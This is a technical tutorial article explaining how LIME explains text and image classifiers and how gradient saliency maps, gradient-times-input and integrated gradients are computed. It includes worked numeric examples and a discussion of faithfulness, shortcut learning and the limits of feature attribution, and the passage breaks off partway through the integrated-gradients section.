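# LIME for text classifiers and saliency maps for image classifiers: how they work and how far they can be trusted

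## What these methods try to explain

LIME and gradient saliency maps are methods for explaining a single output of a classifier, a model that scores each possible label for an input. Both methods assign a number to each part of the input. LIME does this for the words of a text or patches of an image, and a saliency map does it for the pixels of an image. A large number means that the part strongly influenced that output. The two methods define "influence" differently, and much of the argument about them stems from that difference.

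In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how fast an image classifier's score changes as each pixel changes and displayed the rates as a picture, called a saliency map. They credited a similar technique from 2010. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME removes parts of an input at random, records the classifier's scores and fits a small linear model to them.

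### Classifiers and their scores

A text classifier takes in a string of words. One popular example is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that its developers adjusted to sort sentences into positive and negative. It had about 3.7 million downloads in one month, according to Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023). For the sentence "This film was filmed in France", it outputs a probability of 0.89 for "positive", leaving 0.11 for "negative", according to the model's own description, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, on the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

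An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour picture. Simonyan and colleagues explained a network trained on 1.2 million photographs to classify images under 1,000 labels. For each photograph, it gave every label a score. The top-scoring label was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images, a slightly lower error rate than that of the similar network they had modelled it on.

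The raw score of a class is its logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A method can explain either a class's raw score (its logit) or its probability, and the choice matters. Suppose a picture gets a logit of 5 for "car", 3 for "truck" and 0 for "boat". The probability of "car" is then about 88%. If a change to the picture lowers only the truck logit, to 1, the probability of "car" rises to about 98%, although its raw score stays the same. Simonyan and colleagues worked with raw scores because lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise a probability. Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME on the probability. The two founding papers therefore explain different quantities, and a part of the input can affect one without affecting the other.

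### Why test accuracy is not enough

The DistilBERT classifier labels 91.3% of its development sentences correctly, but that figure doesn't show how it treats particular wordings. Replacing "France" with "Afghanistan" in the sentence about the film lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.89 to 0.08. Readers of Language Log found that the model rated a proposal to go out for barbecue about 98% negative. They also found that it labeled "I want to buy" a certain make of car as negative but "I bought" one as positive.

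The reason is the way developers usually measure accuracy. They split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any accident of the collection turns up in both parts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are debris from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The held-out posts carried the same headers, so a rule that is useless anywhere else did well on the test. (This is the inventors' own showcase for their method, and they picked the example.)

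Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule of this kind a "shortcut". It works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. Their toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by location, and a test set with the same layout can't show which rule it uses. The network learned location, and it did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. They also describe a real classifier that found pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from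 a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

If a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it learned a good rule or a shortcut, it can help to find out which parts of the input the model used.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution is one form such an answer can take. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines a feature attribution method as any mapping $\phi$ that takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, where the $j$-th number represents the importance of feature $j$ to the output $f(x)$. A feature may be a word, a pixel or an image patch.

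This definition is so permissive that a function returning random numbers would satisfy it. The value of an attribution therefore depends on how the method computes its numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, concludes that every method relies on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent, what to compare the input with, or how far an altered copy may stray from the original. Two methods that make different assumptions will often disagree about the same prediction, even if neither has a bug. The survey also treats attribution as much narrower than explanation in general, which includes showing similar training examples or stating a rule. It distinguishes attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on the feature from outside.

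LIME and saliency maps both give local explanations, which explain a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Simonyan and colleagues presented one of each in the same paper. They produced saliency maps for given photographs, and they also generated artificial images that maximize the score for a class, intended to show what the network had learned about that class, such as dogs. The distinction matters because people use local explanations to judge the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and they warn that a feature can matter locally but not globally, or the other way round. They proposed showing the user a selection of explained predictions, chosen to be representative. It is hard to say how many are enough, and a handful of sensible-looking examples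 is weak evidence about a model that will process millions of inputs.

The methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it works without opening the model (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). It sends in altered inputs and collects scores, so it needs only black-box access and works equally well on a neural network, a random forest or a service on someone else's server that returns scores. A gradient saliency map requires white-box access, because the software has to run backwards through the network's internal computations to obtain the rates of change. It takes a single backward pass, whereas LIME needs many queries (Ribeiro and colleagues report a timing with 5,000 of them).

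### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people.

A review site's mobile app might add the line "Sent from my phone" to every review written on it. If people on phones happen to leave kinder reviews, a classifier trained on the site could learn to ignore everything except the word "phone". It would then label "A wonderful film. Sent from my phone" as positive. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights "phone" would be faithful, though many users would take it for a fault in the explanation tool.

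Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one, which reflects the model's actual reasoning. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with none. They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Even a measured benefit to users proves little about faithfulness. They describe a fictional tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany correct answers, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the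 model's reasoning.

It is harder to spell out what a model's "reasoning process" is, and they found no standard definition. What they found were assumptions built into the tests that researchers run:

- Some tests assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so that a faithful method should explain them alike. (This looks doubtful to start with, as two different procedures can compute the same function.)
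- Some assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs with similar outputs, so that their explanations should be similar too.
- Tests that erase the top-ranked words and watch the prediction assume that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse the last assumption, and they expect every method to fail a strict test somewhere. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves information out, and for some inputs it will be wrong. On this view, a single counterexample shows very little about a method's overall faithfulness, and it is more useful to know how faithful the method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

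### Three questions a user may bring

Faithfulness also depends on what the user wanted to know. Someone who asks why a model labeled a picture "car" may be asking which inputs the score is sensitive to, which inputs the model needs, or whether the model relies on a shortcut. The answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

Sensitivity measures how much a small change, such as making one pixel slightly brighter, would move the score. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that this answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and not the more basic one of what makes it a car in the first place. The squared sensitivities add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes near this image, and not to the score itself.

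Need concerns taking a feature away, or keeping it and changing everything else. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, split it in two. A feature value is necessary if changing it alone changes the prediction, and sufficient if keeping it guarantees the prediction whatever happens to the rest. They illustrate this with a model that answers yes when

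$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5$$

where each feature is 0 or 1. Take the input with all three at 1, for a sum of 0.6. The sensitivities of the sum are simply 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Now set $x_1$ to 0: the sum drops to 0.2 and the answer flips, so $x_1$ is necessary. Set $x_2$ to 0 instead and the sum is exactly 0.5, so the answer stands, and the same goes for $x_3$. But set both to 0 and the sum is 0.4, which flips the answer again. Nor is $x_1$ sufficient, because alone it only reaches 0.4. A ranking of the three features would not show that the model needs one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ but not both. Text is full of this, since a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful" may well stay positive without either one of them.

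This gap also appears in real data. Mothilal and colleagues took the features that LIME and SHAP (a related method that borrows its formula from game theory) ranked highest and searched for changes that would flip the prediction. On two of their three datasets of income and credit records, changing features outside the top three produced more flipped examples than changing any of the top three. On hospital records with more than 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature flipped predictions more often than changing its first. These datasets are all tables of personal data, so the results may not carry over to text or images, but they are a reason not to read "most important" as "necessary". *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) measures necessity in much the same way, scoring a feature by how often changing it, with the others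 held constant, changes the output.

The question about shortcuts is different because it can't be answered from the model alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of checking whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. An attribution may show weight on the watermark, but a person has to recognize that watermarks are irrelevant to a diagnosis. Some shortcuts also have no specific location in the image. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks of the time classified as an elephant because they relied on texture and largely ignored shape. A map that highlighted the animal would be consistent with relying on either texture or shape. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for LIME, which removes patches of the image.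 If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", the presence or absence of patches can't explain the label.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend fixing the question before choosing a method. They argue that once the question is concrete, querying the model many times can beat many of the more complex attribution methods. Swapping France for Afghanistan was a test of this kind, and it showed clearly, with two queries and no attribution, that the country mattered in that sentence. But somebody had to suspect country names before running the test. The main argument for LIME and saliency maps is that they might reveal shortcuts nobody has thought to test for, like the word "Posting".

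## How LIME explains a text classifier

LIME deletes words from a text at random, so the user doesn't need to suspect a particular word beforehand. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from the remaining words. This model is called a local surrogate because it approximates the classifier only on altered copies of one text, and its coefficients are the explanation. The April 2016 blog post *LIME*, which accompanied the software, uses the sentence "I hate this movie". The classifier would receive variations such as "I hate movie", "I this movie", "I movie" and "I hate", and only the loss of "hate" should make much difference to its output.

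The algorithm in the 2016 paper differs in several details from the one in the Python package that LIME's inventors released. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, wrote out the package's version step by step to prove results about it.

### Making the altered copies

LIME first lists the $d$ distinct words in the text. By default, the LIME package splits the text at every character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t".

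For each copy, the package picks a number $s$ from 1 to $d$ uniformly at random, then picks $s$ words to remove, with every set of that size equally likely. It deletes every occurrence of those words, so if "good" is picked and appears ten times, all ten are deleted. A mask of $d$ ones and zeros records which words remain.

Because the package first draws the number of words to remove, the copies vary widely in how many words they lose. For a text with 100 distinct words, about 50 of the default 5,000 copies lose exactly one word, about 50 lose exactly two, and so on up to about 50 that lose every word. The average copy loses about half its words. If the package tossed a coin for each word instead, the average would be the same, but nearly every copy of a long text would be close to it.

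Most of the copies LIME makes by deleting random words are not grammatical English. The documentation for ELI5's *TextExplainer*, another implementation of LIME, shows a copy of a newsgroup post about kidney stones whose opening sentence has been reduced to "As my kidney , isn' any can ." A classifier was probably never trained on text like this, so its scores on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it treats whole sentences.

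The package can also treat each occurrence of a word separately, so that "good" may matter the first time it appears but not the second. In that mode it replaces each removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ", which keeps the other words in position. According to the documentation, this setting is only for classifiers that use word order. DistilBERT is one of them, so the default is arguably the wrong choice for it and for most other neural text classifiers. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, describes deletion and replacement with a placeholder as alternatives. They give the classifier different text, because removing "a" from "not a good film" by deletion produces "not good film", while replacement produces "not UNKWORDZ good film".

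The package then sends every copy to the classifier and records the probability of the class it is explaining. This is the slowest step. Ribeiro and colleagues ran 5,000 queries in under three seconds on a laptop, but their classifier was a random forest of 1,000 trees (a classifier that averages many decision trees). A large neural network takes much longer.

### Weighting the copies and fitting the model

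LIME is supposed to describe the classifier near the original text, so copies that have lost more words count for less. Each copy gets the weight

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad D = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{s}{d}}$$

where $D$ is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a mask of all ones, and $\nu$ is the kernel width. The default is $\nu = 0.25$. (In the code the number is 25, because the package multiplies distances by 100.) As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight depends only on the share of words removed, and which words they were makes no difference.

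A copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98. The weight falls to 0.50 for a copy that has lost half its words, 0.14 for one that has lost three quarters, and 0.0003 for an empty text. So "local" includes texts quite different from the original, since a review with every second word missing counts half as much as the full review. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and the choice can change the coefficients.

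The last step is a weighted regression. Write $f(z_i)$ for the classifier's probability on copy $i$, and $z'_{ij}$ for the entry in its mask for word $j$. The package looks for the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \pi_i \Big( f(z_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z'_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The first term is the weighted squared error of the surrogate. The second is the ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients toward zero, with $\lambda = 1$ by default. With 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty is tiny compared with the first term. Mardaoui and Garreau set it to zero in their analysis.

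Ribeiro and colleagues stated the problem more generally. Their explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\hat{g}_x = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[ L_x(g) + \Omega(g) \big]$$

Here $G$ is a family of simple models, such as linear models or short decision trees. $L_x$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ imitates the classifier near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The formula balances the two because a model with hundreds of terms might imitate the classifier well and still be useless to a reader. For text, LIME uses the weighted squared error above as $L_x$, and sets $\Omega$ to zero for a linear model that uses at most $K$ words and to infinity for one that uses more.

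Finding the best $K$ words exactly would mean trying every combination, which takes too much computation, so "Why Should I Trust You?" uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. The Lasso is a regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. When the penalty is very high, every coefficient is zero, and as it falls, words enter the model one after another. K-Lasso takes the first $K$ words to enter and refits the model on them using weighted least squares without the penalty. The LIME package offers K-Lasso as an option but uses a different method by default.

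| | Ribeiro and colleagues | LIME package defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a copy | $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ | $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$ with $\nu = 0.25$ |
| Number of copies | 15,000 in their simulated experiments | 5,000 |
| Choosing the words | the first $K$ to enter the Lasso | if $K \le 6$, add the most helpful word repeatedly; otherwise fit all words and keep the largest coefficients |
| Final fit | least squares | ridge with $\lambda = 1$ |
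| Words shown | at most $K$ | at most 10 |

The final fit uses only the chosen words, so asking for six words instead of ten can change the coefficients as well as the length of the list. These defaults have been in place for some time. As of May 2025, the latest change to the code was from July 2024, according to its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *Lime*.

### A three-word example

Take the text "not good film" and a toy classifier that follows three rules. The probability of "positive" is 0.5 if "good" is missing, 0.9 if "good" is there without "not", and 0.1 if both are there. The classifier ignores "film". As a formula, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent:

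$$f = 0.5 + 0.4 \cdot \text{good} - 0.8 \cdot \text{good} \cdot \text{not}$$

The product at the end is an interaction, meaning that "not" has an effect only when "good" is there to negate. LIME's surrogate adds up one number per word and has no product term, so it has to spread the effect over the separate words.

If all eight masks count equally, a word's coefficient is the average probability over the four copies that contain it minus the average over the four that don't. Copies with "not" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.3. Copies without it score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7, so "not" gets −0.4. Copies with "good" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, for an average of 0.5. Copies without it all score 0.5, so "good" gets 0, as does "film".

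The word "not" lowers the probability by 0.8, but only in the half of the copies that contain "good", so its weight is −0.4. The word "good" raises the probability by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is present. These effects cancel, so a user would see the same score of zero for "good" and "film", although the classifier uses "good" and ignores "film". The surrogate predicts 0.7 without "not" and 0.3 with it, and is off by 0.2 on every copy. It accounts for half of the variance in the classifier's outputs ($R^2 = 0.5$).

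The package's default sampling and weights give a different answer. In the limit of many copies, the fit looks like this:

| Copy | Classifier | Chance of a draw | Weight | Share of total weight | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good film | 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.76 | 25% | 0.84 |
| not film | 0.5 | 1/9 | 0.76 | 25% | 0.44 |
| not good | 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.76 | 25% | 0.23 |
| not | 0.5 | 1/9 | 0.24 | 8% | 0.30 |
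| good | 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.24 | 8% | 0.70 |
| film | 0.5 | 1/9 | 0.24 | 8% | 0.91 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 0.77 |
| not good film | 0.1 | none | 1 | none | 0.37 |

The intercept is about 0.77, and the coefficients are about −0.47 for "not", −0.07 for "good" and +0.14 for "film". These values can be checked without solving the regression, because at the best fit the weighted errors over the copies that contain any given word must sum to zero. Three copies contain "film". Two of them have weight 0.764, and the surrogate is too low on them by a total of 0.127. The third has weight 0.240, and the surrogate is too high on it by 0.405. Both 0.764 × 0.127 and 0.240 × 0.405 are about 0.097, so the errors cancel. The same check works for the other two words.

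So "film", a word that the classifier ignores, gets a weight twice as large as that of "good". The sampling scheme causes this. The package deletes at least one word from every copy it draws, so it never draws the full text. It does include the original as the first row of its data, but one row in 5,000 has little effect. The classifier gives 0.1 only when "not" and "good" are both present, and the only drawn copy with both is "not good", which lacks "film". Among the drawn copies, then, the lowest score occurs only when "film" is missing, so the regression gives "film" a positive weight. If the package drew all eight masks equally often and kept its weights, the coefficients would be about −0.62, −0.22 and −0.01, the last of these for "film".

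This artifact is usually less severe than it looks in a three-word text. In a longer review, many copies keep all three words, so any one ignored word should get much less stray weight. The interaction remains a problem in texts of any length.

It helps to compare the coefficients with what each word does in the full text, where deleting "not" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Word | Effect in the full text | Coefficient, all masks equal | Coefficient, default settings |
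|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.47 |
| good | −0.4 | 0 | −0.07 |
| film | 0 | 0 | +0.14 |

A LIME coefficient is an average over many copies of the text with different words removed, so it can reveal effects that deleting one word at a time would miss. Take a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and a classifier that gives 0.9 if it finds at least one of them and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting either word alone leaves the output at 0.9, so a one-word deletion test would score both at zero. LIME also tries copies that lack both. If the four combinations of keeping or removing these words are weighted equally, each word gets +0.4, which shows the user that the pair matters.

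### Reading the output

LIME's explanation of a single post raised the suspicion that a classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism was relying on the header word "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed this by counting how often the word appeared in each class. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters. The team also collected 819 web pages on each topic from outside the newsgroups, and the classifier got only 57.3% of them right, where guessing would get 50%.

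The 2016 blog post gives an example using a random forest trained on the same two newsgroups. The forest scored 92.4% on the test set. For one post it gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57, and LIME assigned 0.14 of that to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Both words come from a single header line, "NNTP-Posting-Host", which the splitting rule breaks into three words. If the surrogate is right, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and according to *LIME* the real probability is close to that. Adding up coefficients works here because the forest behaves almost linearly around this post, but it would fail badly on "not good film".

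This check is worth the one extra query it takes. ELI5's documentation includes an example with the post about kidney stones, which a classifier had assigned to a medical newsgroup with a probability of 0.995. Deleting six words that the explanation had highlighted, including "kidney", "stones" and "pain", lowered the probability to 0.376.

The signs of the coefficients are easy to misread, because a positive coefficient means that the word pushes toward the class LIME is explaining, which may not be the predicted class. By default, the LIME package explains the class with index 1, whatever the prediction was. In a two-class task, this only means that a text from the other class will show mostly words with negative coefficients. With twenty classes, the default may explain a class that the classifier gave very little probability, so the user has to request the top-scoring labels instead.

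The explanations of different classes are also related. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, in the limit of many copies, LIME is linear in the model, which means that the explanation of the sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. The class probabilities add up to one on every copy, and the explanation of a constant function gives every word a coefficient of zero. A word's coefficients over all the classes therefore add up to zero, as long as each fit keeps the same words. With two classes, a word's coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign. With more than two, a word may count against "medicine" merely because it counts strongly for "graphics".

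The coefficients are in units of probability, so 0.14 means 14 percentage points. This makes them hard to compare between texts. If the classifier's probability for a label stays near 1 until most of the words are removed, every coefficient may be small, even though some of the words are strong evidence for the label.

### The fit score

A linear model may imitate the classifier poorly, even near one text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The package computes the weighted $R^2$, the share of the variance in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and the surrogate's own prediction for the original text. The plain list of words and weights includes neither number, so a user has to look them up.

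A low score is a clear warning. ELI5's documentation demonstrates this with an artificial classifier that labels a text "medicine" if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The explanation correctly highlighted "medication" but missed the rule about length, because its surrogate used only words and pairs of words as features. On a fresh set of altered copies, with copies closer to the original counted more heavily, the surrogate agreed with the classifier's label 79% of the time, compared with 99% for the kidney-stones classifier. Agreement rose to 100% when the developers gave the surrogate an extra feature for odd and even length, which they could do only because they knew the rule.

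A high $R^2$ is much weaker evidence. In the "not good film" example, the default settings raise $R^2$ from 0.5 to 0.72 but put a false weight on "film". The surrogate's prediction for the full text is more revealing, since it is 0.37 and the classifier's is 0.1.

ELI5's second demonstration is more worrying because it uses a classifier that somebody might really build, one that works on sequences of four or five characters instead of whole words. The surrogate agreed with the classifier on 92% of the copies. The KL divergence between their probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.020, the same as for the successful explanation of the kidney-stones post. The explanation looked reasonable but differed from the classifier's true weights, which the developers could read directly. Deleting whole words never leaves part of a word in a copy, so the copies can't show what the classifier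 does inside words. The score can't either, because it is measured on the same kind of copies. The developers conclude that a wrong assumption of this sort may be impossible to detect from the scores.

Deleting single characters instead is possible but requires many copies. Agreement was only 56% with 5,000 copies. It rose to 86% with 50,000, but explaining one post then took longer than training the classifier. Making only small changes to the original doesn't help either. When the developers altered at most three characters per copy, the surrogate matched the classifier's label on 99.9% of copies because the label almost never changed, but the KL divergence rose to 0.71.

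Knab and colleagues list poor fidelity as one of five recurring problems with LIME, and attribute it to unsuitable samples, overly simple surrogates and badly chosen features. The fit score can reveal that a surrogate is too simple for the copies it was fitted to, but not whether those copies were suitable.

### Choosing which predictions to inspect

To choose the representative predictions that a user should see, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called submodular pick, which looks for a small set that covers the words the classifier uses most. It starts by running LIME on many texts and putting the absolute coefficients into a table $W$, with a row for each text and a column for each word. Every word $j$ then gets an overall importance

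$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

which is high for words that matter in many texts. The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations, and the method looks for the set of $B$ texts with the highest coverage.

Suppose LIME has explained three posts. In post A, "Posting" has a coefficient of 0.16 and "Host" has 0.09. Post B has only "Posting", at 0.20, and post C has only "church", at 0.09. The importance of "Posting" is $\sqrt{0.16 + 0.20} = 0.6$, while "Host" and "church" get 0.3 each. Post A covers 0.9, B covers 0.6 and C covers 0.3, so the method picks A first. B would then add nothing, since the user has already seen "Posting". C would add 0.3, so with a budget of two, the user sees A and C.

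Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm builds the set one text at a time, each time adding the text that increases coverage the most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a text adds less as the set grows, so this greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% ($1 - 1/e$) of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users. They added ten artificial words to product reviews so that the words predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. Then they trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user looked at some explanations, distrusted every artificial word in them, and chose the forest that relied on those words less. Over 800 runs, choosing the texts by submodular pick led the user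 to the better forest more often than choosing them at random, and the advantage was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. The simulated user recognized every artificial word, which a real user may not do. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the method with crowd workers.

The method also has limitations. It counts a word as covered if its coefficient is nonzero, however small, so an important word can be covered by an explanation in which it has almost no weight. A shortcut that affects only a few texts gets a low importance and may never appear in the selected explanations. The table consists of LIME coefficients, so any errors in them carry over. The method also needs many queries. By default, the LIME package explains 1,000 inputs to pick five, which takes five million queries at 5,000 copies per input.

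### Image patches instead of words

For images, LIME uses patches instead of words. A standard segmentation algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and each altered copy has some of them greyed out or filled with their average colour. The rest of the procedure is the same, except that the package makes 1,000 copies by default and turns each patch on or off independently, so a typical copy is missing about half the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a photograph that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, and the patches that counted towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Each explanation took around ten minutes at the time. LIME gives each patch a single number,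 so it can't show which pixels inside the patch mattered.

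## How saliency maps for image classifiers are computed

A gradient saliency map assigns a separate number to each pixel, and the simplest version needs no altered copies of the image. Later methods repeat the basic calculation, multiply its result by another quantity or change its rules, and they can produce very different maps of the same image.

### The plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a pixel's weight directly measures its influence. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image $I_0$. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class's logit $S_c$:

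$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Like LIME, the gradient gives a linear approximation of the classifier around one input. But the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to that input, whereas LIME fits its linear model to copies of the input with parts removed, sometimes as much as half the content.

A toy network with two pixels shows how the backward pass finds the derivatives. Let $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The pixels feed three hidden units, each of which applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

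$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 0.6, \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = 0, \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 1$$

$$S = 2h_1 + 3h_2 - h_3 = 0.2$$

This is the forward pass. The backward pass starts from the score, whose derivatives with respect to the three units are 2, 3 and −1. The second unit is off because its input was negative, so a small change in the pixels doesn't change its output, and the backward pass replaces its 3 with 0. Adding the contributions through the other two units gives a derivative of 2 − 1 = 1 for $x_1$ and −2 − 1 = −3 for $x_2$. As expected, brightening $x_2$ by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.03, to 0.17.

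In a real network, one backward pass gives the derivatives for all the pixels at once. A colour picture has three per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $k$ runs over red, green and blue. The display then usually shows the largest value as white and zero as black. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, because they classified photographs in the same way.

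### What a bright pixel means

A small change to a pixel that is bright in the saliency map would move the class score more than the same change to a darker one. In the toy network, $x_2$ is three times as bright as $x_1$. Increasing $x_2$ would lower the score, but the map doesn't show this because the absolute value removes the sign. The map also doesn't show how much a pixel contributes to the current score, or what would happen if somebody painted over it. Painting over a pixel is usually a large change, and the derivative may be quite different as the pixel's value changes.

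A bright pixel need not lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to correspond to the object's location, but warned that a map might capture only the object's most distinctive part. To outline whole objects, they took colour samples from the brightest 5% of the map as "object" and the dimmest 30% as "background", then gave these to a segmentation algorithm. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per image, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without boxes drawn around objects, but the maps needed the separate segmentation step to locate whole objects.

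### Gradient times input

A simple way to get from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of the pixel:

$$a_i = x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying by the input takes almost no computation beyond the plain map. For a linear model without a constant term, each product is exactly what that input contributes to the score. In the toy network, the products are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, which add up to the score of 0.2 because this network also has no constant terms. Most real networks have them, so their products may not add up to the score.

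Multiplying the derivatives by the input always gives a pixel with the value 0 an attribution of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognizes the ball. The multiplication also copies the photograph's edges into the map, even where the derivatives have no edges. This makes the map look sharper, but some of that sharpness comes from the photograph and not from the model.

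### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both methods fail when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ fell to 0. This is called saturation. The gradient is correct, since a small change at $x = 2$ does not change the output, but it assigns no importance to the feature that produced the output. LIME can have the same problem if its altered copies all stay in the flat part of the function.

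Saturation also occurs in real image classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) tracks the output of Inception V4, a 1,000-class image classifier, as a photograph fades in from a baseline. The output for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the derivatives at the full photograph may be small even for pixels the network depends on. Taking derivatives of the probability instead of the logit makes this worse, because the softmax also flattens near a probability of 1. At a probability of 0.99, a small change in the class's logit changes the probability by only about 1% as much.

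Integrated gradients solves the problem by adding up derivatives over the whole fade. Let $x'$ be the baseline and $F$ the output to be explained. The pictures along the way are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, and by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

where the derivatives on the right are those at the current picture. Integrating the left side over the whole path gives the total change in the output. Integrating the right side term by term splits this total among the pixels, and each pixel's share is its attribution:

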